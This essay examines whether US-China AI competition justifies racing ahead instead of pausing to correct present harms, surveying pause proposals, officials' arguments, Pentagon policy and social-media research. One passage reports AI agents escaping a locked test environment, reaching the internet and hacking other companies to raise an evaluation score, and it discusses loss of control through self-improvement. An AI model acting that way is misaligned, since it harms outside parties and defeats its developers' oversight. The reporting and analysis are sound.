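# Does competition between AI powers justify continuing at speed rather than pausing to correct existing harms?

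## What is being argued over, and how the argument reached this point

The AI race is the competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. It is often given as a reason not to slow AI down. The dispute arises when doctors, parents or regulators tell a government that AI products already on the market are hurting its citizens, and ask it to stop the companies until they have fixed the problems. Officials answer that they cannot, because a rival power would carry on and overtake them. Some people accept that answer and want to continue at speed. Others want a stop until developers correct the harms. A third camp, which grew quickly in 2026 and now includes several heads of AI companies, wants to slow down without stopping.

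When reporters asked President Donald Trump in September 2026 whether he would support slowing AI over cybersecurity and safety fears, he gave the official answer in one word, China, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). The same answer would have worked if they had asked about harm to today's users. Part of the difficulty is that one answer can be given to several requests that have little else in common.

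AI powers are the states able to build or host the most capable AI systems, at present mainly the United States and China. They compete over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI, was at the frontier in March 2023 but has since been surpassed. A power's lead is how far its best AI is ahead of a rival's, usually measured in months.

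### Four things people call a pause

A training pause stops companies from building more capable models but leaves existing ones in use. The best-known request for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that products already on the market would stay there. A chatbot that was doing harm in 2023 could therefore have kept doing it throughout the six-month pause the letter requested, even if every company had complied.

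In a deployment halt, a company withdraws a product that people already use, or a government blocks the release of a new one. In the same week as the 2023 letter, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to stop new releases of OpenAI's GPT models. In June 2026 the US government banned Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two advanced models from the American company Anthropic, because officials feared that users could get around their cybersecurity guard rails. The ban lasted a couple of weeks. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the White House had to use export-control law because the country has no AI-specific safety statute. Fortune (2026) reported that officials also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 that summer.

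The US government stopped two leading American products, acting alone, when officials thought the danger was serious enough, so "we cannot stop" is not literally true of it. Those halts were short and affected few models, so they are weak evidence about what would be lost in a long one.

Pacing means improving models more slowly, without stopping, so that safeguards keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agrees. He expects progress to stay rapid but thinks it "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

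Ordinary regulation attaches conditions to AI development and sale, such as tests before release, incident reports, and liability when a product injures someone, without aiming to slow either. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted lasting rules of this kind as well as a temporary pause. Opponents tend to treat regulation and slowdown as the same thing, and a rule strict enough to delay a release is hard to tell from a brief deployment halt. Trump objected that the company heads who called for a slowdown were asking for regulation which, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and Altman concedes that safety work of this sort has significant costs.

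### Alone or together, and against which danger

A pause can be unilateral, with one power stopping alone, or mutual, with all the leading powers stopping together. The appeal to a rival's conduct is an argument against a unilateral pause. People who make it usually have in mind the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the label to companies and countries alike, since whoever slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. The label is accurate only if each side would rather race even against a rival that had stopped, which is far from obvious for AI.

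The security dilemma is a related problem. One state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe. An American programme to stay ahead of China gives China a reason to speed up, which then confirms American fears.

Falling behind in AI looks intolerable because of the idea that the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals. Trump's slogan, "Whoever wins AI, wins", makes sense only if the prize is roughly that large. In an ordinary market, falling behind would merely be expensive.

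One route to such a prize is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. If this happens, a lead of a few months could widen very fast. Safety researchers worry about this process most because it might end in loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop. A partial version has begun, though models still cannot build their successors without human intervention. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

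Loss of control is one of the feared catastrophes, which have not happened and may never happen. Existing social harms are damage to people or institutions from AI already in use.

In principle, any kind of pause can go with either set of actors and either sort of danger, but in practice the proposals fall into a few combinations. The large open letters call for mutual action against future catastrophe. Company executives mostly want mutual pacing, with a few first steps that a firm can take by itself. The US government has halted deployments alone over particular security worries. One odd combination comes from David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and a hostile critic of the coordinated slowdown, who told worried companies to slow down unilaterally. He wrote, "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", in a post that Garekar quotes.

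### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audits. The institute was already arguing that six months was too short for rivals to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may be uncontrollable.

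No pause followed. Six months later Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not halted because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Amodei has since given a different reason for thinking the idea premature. He thinks the models of 2023 were so weak that studying them would have taught researchers little about how to control strong ones.

American policy then moved towards speed. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI oversight and ordered his agencies to plan for continued American dominance in AI. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, proposed faster innovation with less federal scrutiny.

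On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of AI vastly more capable than humans until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon all signed (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and the institute soon counted almost 65,000 names. The signatories disagreed about what the statement demanded. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, in the institute's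 own announcement (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

In 2026 calls for restraint began to come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic disclosed in April that its unreleased Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the episode had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, which is a small real example of a unilateral pause, though by a company rather than a state.

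A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that it had 1,134 signatures at launch, and the software developer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked Washington to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That restraint helped to attract signatories such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both their companies endorsed the text.

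*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a rough count in which about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division signed the letter, with a much higher share among senior staff. The post also reports that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the employees were "softpedaling" the danger.

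Pressure for something firmer grew in September. On September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety sent a letter asking all the frontier laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). Around September 12, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, outside scrutiny and eventual coordination with China. Altman backed him, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs the most sought-after AI chips, pushed back.

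Trump answered on September 13, in Ireland, that the United States led China and he wanted to keep it that way. He allowed that guardrails were possible but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He was making two separate arguments, that the dangers are imaginary and that the United States should stay ahead of China. The second matters only if the first is wrong, because imaginary dangers would be no reason to slow down even without a rival. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centers (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). Chinese officials, meanwhile, were promoting cooperation and rejecting the idea of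 AI governance as a contest, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).

The administration acted more mildly in the autumn than its language suggested. By late November the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued an accord recommending outside evaluators for AI companies. Amodei (2026) welcomed both steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

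Amodei's company, Anthropic, nevertheless announced on November 30 that it had delayed training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. Eleven days earlier, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has adopted a training pause.

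### Stopping for the sake of present harms

Existing harms get little attention in nearly all these documents. The 2023 letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but mostly as things to come, and its proposed pause covered only models more powerful than any then on sale. When critics asked whether the institute cared about present harms, its staff replied that discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers were "deeply concerning", but for remedies they pointed to other measures, such as the European Union's AI Act. In October 2023 the institute and the youth group Encode Justice published another letter, which addressed current and future harms together and requested three US policies under the heading of licensing.

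A demand to stop AI until companies repair the damage it is already doing therefore needs different arguments from the older demand to stop it to prevent a catastrophe. The older demand rests on a forecast, which sceptics can reject, but its supporters have a good answer to the objection that rivals will not stop. A system that escapes control is bad for the country that built it and for everyone else, so China has its own reasons to hold back, and finishing first is worth little.

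For present harms, the strengths and weaknesses are reversed. Investigators can examine the evidence now, without a forecast, but an American whom a chatbot has misled about a medicine gives Beijing no reason to slow down. Advocates of a pause to correct such harms therefore cannot appeal to the rival's self-interest. They have to argue that a government owes its citizens protection whatever a rival does, or that repairing the harms would reduce the lead less than officials suppose. They also need a different policy tool, such as regulation or a halt to deployment, because the harms come from products in use, while the fear of losing the race is mostly about training.

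## The case for continuing at speed

People who want to continue at speed seldom set out their whole argument. Written as numbered steps, it runs:

1. Very powerful AI is technically possible soon.
2. Whoever leads when it arrives gains a large military and economic advantage.
3. China will keep building it whether or not the United States stops.
4. A Chinese victory would be worse than the harms that come from haste.
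5. So a unilateral pause gives up a great deal and prevents little.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) carefully reconstruct, then reject, the argument that a state should aim its AI policy at reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. By AGI they mean systems at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking, and able to pursue complex goals for long periods on their own. They find that the argument rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not would bring a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other power is already racing, or probably will.

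The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, that AGI could do most or all human labour and that large groups of such systems working together would speed up growth and invention. A country far ahead in wealth and technology could then turn its position into military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum insist that a competition is a "race" only if the winner gains a decisive advantage, which is why there is no "GDP race". Without that advantage, the winner cannot dominate everyone else, and the losers may catch up in time.

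Their list leaves out the comparison in step 4. Showing that it matters who wins does not establish how much damage a country should accept to win, and public statements of the argument tend to omit this comparison.

### The steps in their holders' words

Government and industry mostly agree on the first step. In a post on how America can stay ahead, Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the company's Mythos model was a step toward AGI, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026). Trump's position is less clear. Garekar reported that he phoned a conference in Los Angeles that month to call the fears about AI "a hoax" and promise that robots would not take over the world. He also insisted that whoever wins AI wins. His promise and his claim about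 winning can both be true only if AI becomes powerful enough to settle a contest between great powers and still does what its owners want. This is a technical prediction that many researchers doubt.

The best-known text for the second step is a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that in the race towards it "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made winning the race official policy, calling it "imperative" that the United States and its allies do so.

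A more modest version of the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *AI Race*, an essay published in the ChinaTalk newsletter around the time of the 2023 pause letter, Prasad and Welch argue from ordinary economic strength. They say that Germany and Japan had the better forces early in the Second World War, but the Allies' industrial base then overwhelmed them. America could arm quickly because it already had large civilian industries, such as car factories that helped make tanks and planes. AI that improves civilian research, logistics and manufacturing would provide a similar reserve of capacity. If China got economically transformative AI first, the gap between the two economies could grow exponentially.

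House Speaker Mike Johnson has been the bluntest about the third step. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN in an interview on September 13, 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he told reporters that losing the edge to China would have serious security implications for "every American family" (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, *US speaker rejects AI pause, warns of losing edge to China*, reprinted from Al Jazeera).

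Johnson assumes that China would carry on. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, supports this assumption by arguing that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In NIPP's view, American courts would hold American firms to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese firms ignored it. The think tank compares this to Germany under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union under nuclear arms control. If NIPP is right, a mutual pause would fail for the same reason as a unilateral one, so anyone who accepts this version of step 3 has no reason to support negotiations either.

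Johnson makes an exception that weakens his own premise. He said on both occasions that the companies may slow down if they like, and that he objects only to Congress making them do it. But if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all chose to slow down, America's lead would shrink as much as it would under a law. He could answer that companies can reverse a voluntary slowdown in a day, whereas Congress might take years to repeal a statute, and he told CNN that regulation could "smother American innovation". That is a fair worry about legislation, but it has little to do with China.

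On step 4, Bessent said in June 2026 that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The venture-capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, has used almost the same phrase. The underlying fear is that an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage would make its dominance permanent, abolish free elections and entrench total control over its population. A faulty chatbot looks minor by comparison. But the comparison depends on how likely that outcome is and how much a given delay would raise the odds, and officials have given neither figure.

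Bessent's later statements are harder to reconcile with a pure race. In October he said AI companies must take responsibility for their risks and announced that the United States would propose an incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). By November the two governments had a dialogue in which they could exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. It contains no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). So officials hold a narrower position than their slogans suggest, because they will take safety measures, including joint ones, as long as these do not slow AI development.

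Step 5 is a much stronger argument against pausing to prevent dangerous systems than against pausing to correct present harms. If China would build a dangerous system anyway, an American pause does not remove the danger, and "prevents little" is a reasonable description. But when an American product hurts an American user, fixing or withdrawing it protects that user whatever Chinese laboratories do. Supporters of speed can reply that users would switch to Chinese models, some of which anyone can download and modify for free. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports that people downloaded one of these, Qwen, three billion times in six months. This is a serious objection to a general withdrawal of American chatbots, but hardly a reason not to repair them.

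### A lead that nobody can win back

Chris Brose, president of the defence technology firm Anduril, makes the sharpest version of the argument, which the columnist Thiessen (2026) took up in *The AI danger that matters most*, published in the Washington Post that September. Had the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, the United States could have caught up by building missiles faster. Unlike missiles, AI increasingly helps to build its own successor, so the country with the better model also has the better tool for making the next one. "There's such a thing as losing a lead that is never recoverable," Brose said. An undated Washington Examiner op-ed, *AI is America’s strategic asset China plans to dominate*, makes the same claim about falling behind.

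If AI progress accelerates, the same lag in time becomes a larger gap in capability. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one always six months behind, and suppose for simplicity that a single number can measure capability. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower (2 to the power 6/12). If AI-assisted research cuts the doubling time to two months, the leader is eight times as capable (2 to the power 6/2), even though the lag is still six months.

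Brose is therefore right that self-improvement can turn a small lead in time into a large lead in power. But self-improvement alone does not make the lead "never recoverable". In the example, the follower still reaches every level the leader reached, half a year later, and the gap in power closes if progress eventually levels off. For the lead to be permanent, the leader must use its temporary superiority to hold the follower back, or the follower must run short of something it needs, such as chips. The follower must also be unable to copy the leader.

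The evidence so far casts doubt on that last condition, because a lead is not unrecoverable if others can copy the leader. Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms engage in distillation, training their own models on the outputs of closed American ones, which lets a follower get a leader's abilities cheaply. Anthropic says Chinese models are close behind partly because of large-scale distillation, along with talent and loopholes in export controls. The defenders' best answer is that America might not be able to copy a Chinese leader in the same way, because a Chinese laboratory with a decisive system would have every reason to keep others from accessing it.

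Prasad and Welch disagree with Brose but support the same policy. They distinguish definite races, which have a finishing line and a permanent winner, from indefinite ones, in which relative position always matters but either side can reverse a loss. They argue that AI is an indefinite race, like the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. They worry that if China drew level for a while and its leaders expected to fall behind again, those leaders might decide to move against Taiwan while they could. They call this now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a term they take from the historian Nick Mulder.

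The danger of pausing depends on which of them is right. If losses are reversible, a government can limit the risk of a short pause in other ways, for instance by strengthening deterrence around Taiwan. If they are irreversible, a country that pauses at the wrong moment could lose everything. But Brose's version also implies a danger in racing, because a China that believed America was about to take a permanent lead would have a very strong reason to act first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing.

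By Brose's reasoning, speed is most valuable during rapid self-improvement, which is also when safety researchers most fear loss of control. He accepts that "we have to be as careful about it as humanly possible" but rules out slowing down. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can be that careful at full speed.

### "Imperfect alignment" and the Pentagon

The American military has gone further than other parts of the government. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, told its leadership in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment is the extent to which an AI system acts as its users and designers intend.

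The orders require the department to be able to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and tells them to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". Officials who refuse a data request from the department's AI office have seven days to justify the refusal. New contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", so suppliers cannot impose their own restrictions on lawful military applications.

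Seven projects are to set the pace. Each has one accountable leader who reports progress every month, and first demonstrations are due within six months. One project develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons in hours. A third gives the department's three million personnel access to leading models.

Hegseth reasons that armies learn by using things. A force that fields a tool early gets feedback within days and can update it before the enemy adapts, so he wants the department to measure how quickly it deploys. This is plausible for software that drafts reports, but less so for systems that help to select targets, where the first people to suffer from imperfect alignment may be the soldiers relying on them. The memo contains no estimate of either risk, so "outweigh" is a judgement rather than a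 calculation. In a speech on the same policy, Hegseth called barriers in testing and contracting "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Testing can be slow, but it is also how a commander finds out whether a system works.

Trump's own directive on military AI, signed five months later, is more cautious about this. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the directive as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. But the directive also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", with testing and verification, and keeps commanders responsible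 for how their people use it. It justifies haste partly by alleging that America's competitors deploy military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight".

Both documents are mainly about adoption. A training pause would leave most of Hegseth's programme intact, because his department could keep installing the best existing models, though it would not get newer ones.

### What delay costs

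A second argument for speed, which does not depend on competition with China, is that useful AI helps fewer people if it arrives later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as one of three supporting arguments for racing. If well-behaved AGI could cure diseases, counteract ageing and raise economic growth, then, other things being equal, sooner is better. In *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, the columnist Doescher (2026) argues that weak AI is the danger.

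One benefit of AI, better detection of breast cancer at screening, has already been measured well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the images without it, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. The trial did not show how many lives the earlier detection saves.

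A frontier pause would almost certainly not have delayed this benefit. The system in the trial is a specialised program for reading mammograms, and the researchers began enrolling women in 2021, well before GPT-4 existed. Neither the training pause proposed in 2023 nor a halt on chatbots would have affected it. Only a stop to medical AI in general, or to all AI, would have kept it from patients. The trial is also evidence against the idea that benefits depend on haste, since researchers established this one through years of controlled testing.

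Supporters of speed can fairly answer that mammography is the wrong example, because they have in mind benefits that only much more capable systems could bring. Someone who dies during a six-month pause does not get the cure that arrives in the seventh month, and advocates of a pause should count that loss. But the size of the loss depends on a forecast of what future models will do, as does the size of a feared catastrophe, so it is inconsistent to dismiss one as speculation while relying on the other.

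A third argument is that delay may improve safety less than it appears to. Alignment researchers learn most from the strongest systems, because results from weaker ones may not carry over. Capable models can also do some of the research, so slowing their development would slow safety work too. Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 was premature for a similar reason. This argument depends, however, on companies using their new capabilities for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, then disbanded the team responsible in 2024, reportedly without ever giving it the promised computing power.

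### Does the argument excuse any harm at all?

If losing to China would come close to ending freedom, almost no harm an AI product does to its users could outweigh that loss. Critics can object that the same argument would excuse fraud, addictive products for children or dangerous medical advice, as long as someone could claim that preventing them took time.

People have already stretched the argument a long way in practice. OpenAI used the race with China to oppose rules on training AI with copyrighted material. Leavy objects to independent evaluators inside laboratories and to capability checks before release, neither of which stops anyone from training a model. Laffin (2026) seems to accept the objection but still supports racing. *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to* argues that Americans no longer share the morality that regulation would require, so the realistic course is to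 "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small".

Most supporters of continuing at speed would say that they weigh the harms and that some harms are too great to accept. Prasad and Welch want America to extend its lead "unless existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming". Johnson spoke of finding "the right balance" with the companies. The administration's temporary ban on two Anthropic models shows that it also has a limit. Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, would add that the law already punishes careless firms, since he warned AI companies of "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

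These replies save the argument, but if it rests on weighing tradeoffs, mentioning China is not enough to reject a particular safeguard. Anyone who makes the argument has to estimate roughly how many months the safeguard would delay development and how much that delay would matter. An age check on a chatbot or a duty to report incidents would barely slow the training of the next frontier model, while a long halt to all training would delay it substantially. The premises therefore support resisting a long halt but have almost no bearing on the smaller measures.

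### The people who profit from it

Some of the argument's supporters also have a commercial interest in it. The News International describes it as one that the AI industry has pushed for years to avoid regulation. Brose's company sells autonomous weapons, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has dismissed AI risks as overblown, sells AI chips. Even Anthropic's case for keeping America ahead relies on export controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a panellist named Edelman suggested that on the American side the race was partly "a rationalization of policy" after the fact.

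Sacks thought Amodei's call for a slowdown smacked of "regulatory capture", in which an established firm seeks rules that its newer rivals will struggle to meet. He also thought Anthropic had another selfish motive, fear of lawsuits. Vice President JD Vance remarked that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". TechRadar's opinion piece *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted in September that none of the executives calling for restraint had named a model that would be delayed as a result. Anthropic did delay a model in November.

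Both sides have money at stake, so their motives are no guide to whether the premises are true, though they help identify which claims need outside checking. Anyone can assess whether an authoritarian victory would be terrible, but the companies hold much of the evidence on how soon very powerful AI will arrive and how much a month's delay would matter. They have used that evidence to argue for speed when a rule threatened them, and some now use it to argue for a slower pace.

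## The case for stopping until existing harms are corrected

Few people who want AI companies to stop and repair the damage deny that China is a rival. They have four replies to "we cannot stop", and a person can accept one while rejecting the rest:

- A country that harms its own people in order to win becomes weaker.
- Harms are piling up faster than courts, schools and regulators can deal with them.
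- A government owes its citizens protection whatever a rival does.
- China is largely a pretext, which technology companies were using against regulation before ChatGPT existed.

The best-known advocates each lean on one or two of these, and what they ask for often doesn't match the argument they give.

### "We beat China to social media"

Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticised addictive social media before it turned to AI. He accepts that national strength matters but argues that America is measuring it wrongly. "We beat China to social media," he told the political scientist Ian Bremmer in GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*, and "it made us radically weaker". He thinks AI companies are repeating the mistake by building chatbots that flatter users and keep them talking, because heavy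 use brings in training data and impresses investors. If people become lonelier and stop doing their own homework as a result, he would not count a better model as a win. He thinks countries are really competing over who is better at "applying and governing" technology.

Harris asks for liability laws, limits on AI companions for children and stronger protection for whistleblowers, not a general stop. He told Bremmer that he does not want to constrain industrial uses of AI, and he wants the American military to keep level with its rivals. His argument therefore supports holding back certain consumer products while factories and laboratories carry on.

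The comparison with China is also inexact. China has social media, including WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. It also releases AI to the public in this way, contrary to what Bremmer suggested. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, for example, is a mass-market product. China has differed more in how it governs these products. Douyin, for instance, limits users under 14 to 40 minutes a day. That fits Harris's point about governing, though strict rules do not always work. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed a very large set of playing records and found no credible evidence that heavy play declined after China's 2019 limits on children's video gaming.

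### What happened when people quit Facebook

Harris offered no measure of how much weaker America had become, but economists have measured part of this weakening by paying people to leave social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to give up the site for four weeks. They then randomly chose some of those who would accept $102 or less to quit before the 2018 midterm elections.

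The quitters gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with family and friends. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. An index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but knowledge of the news also fell, by 0.19.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues then ran two much larger experiments with Meta's cooperation, enrolling 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024). About a quarter deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the vote, and the rest for only one week. This time the effects on polarisation, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate were all close to zero. A companion paper in 2025 found that deactivation improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041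 for Instagram users. These gains are real but small, and fall far short of "radically weaker".

Harris's defenders can fairly say that such experiments miss most of what he describes. One person who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it, under politicians who campaign on it. The participants were also adults, while much of the worry is about children. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) partly avoided this problem by studying Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006, when whole student bodies gained access at once. Mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations, again a modest effect, though from a much more primitive product.

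Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found a different kind of harm, in which many people were using a product they would rather nobody had. On average, the students they surveyed wanted $59 to quit TikTok on their own, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, quit together. Companies that say they would slow down if their competitors did too are describing a similar trap.

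None of this research measures national strength. Early success in social media also gave the United States some of its richest companies, and Facebook's researchers built PyTorch, software that much of the world now uses to train AI. Nobody has fully weighed those gains against the damage to mental health and politics. The evidence supports Harris's claim that a product can spread everywhere and leave many of its users slightly worse off, but his claim about American power remains a conjecture. His policy doesn't depend on that conjecture, however, because limits on AI companions for children would barely slow frontier AI.

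### Harms that outrun the institutions

The second argument is that AI is moving too fast for democratic government to keep up. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sanders's office, gives the purpose as slowing AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Sanders feared that Congress was "totally unprepared" for changes already under way, as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

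Suppose AI products cause 100 serious new cases of harm a month, and courts and regulators can deal with 60. The backlog grows by 40 a month. If companies keep releasing products and new cases rise to 200 a month, it grows by 140. A training pause would prevent some of that rise and give institutions time to expand, but it would not bring new cases below 100 a month. Shrinking the backlog immediately would require a deployment halt, better products or more regulators.

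Social media gives the argument some support. Facebook opened in 2004, and the first national ban on social media accounts for under-16s, Australia's, took effect in December 2025. But the same history suggests that legislators had enough time to act. Social media products changed far more slowly than AI does, and the US Congress still did very little in two decades. A pause of fixed length, like the six months proposed in 2023, could easily pass with as little done. Someone who takes the accumulation argument seriously should prefer a pause that ends only when the harms have been corrected.

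### What a government owes whatever a rival does

Much of this rests on a moral argument that politicians rarely spell out. Ocasio-Cortez came close when she said that Congress had a "moral obligation" to stop the expansion of data centres. Her examples were immigration agents using AI to watch Americans, social media users making sexual deepfakes of women and children, and data centres raising household electricity bills. The people harmed in these cases did not choose to use an AI product. Unlike someone who signs up for a chatbot, a girl whose classmates fake a nude picture of her has not accepted any risk.

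The moral claim is that a rival's bad behaviour does not entitle anyone to injure such people. The opposing argument is known in philosophy as "if I don't do it, someone else will". Bernard Williams discussed it in 1973 using the case of George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more zealous man will take the job and the work will go faster. Williams did not think this settled the matter, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do. AI executives often reason the other way. Aza Raskin, Harris's co-founder, said in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win* that people in Silicon Valley believe their values are better than everyone else's, and conclude that they are morally obliged to build the technology first.

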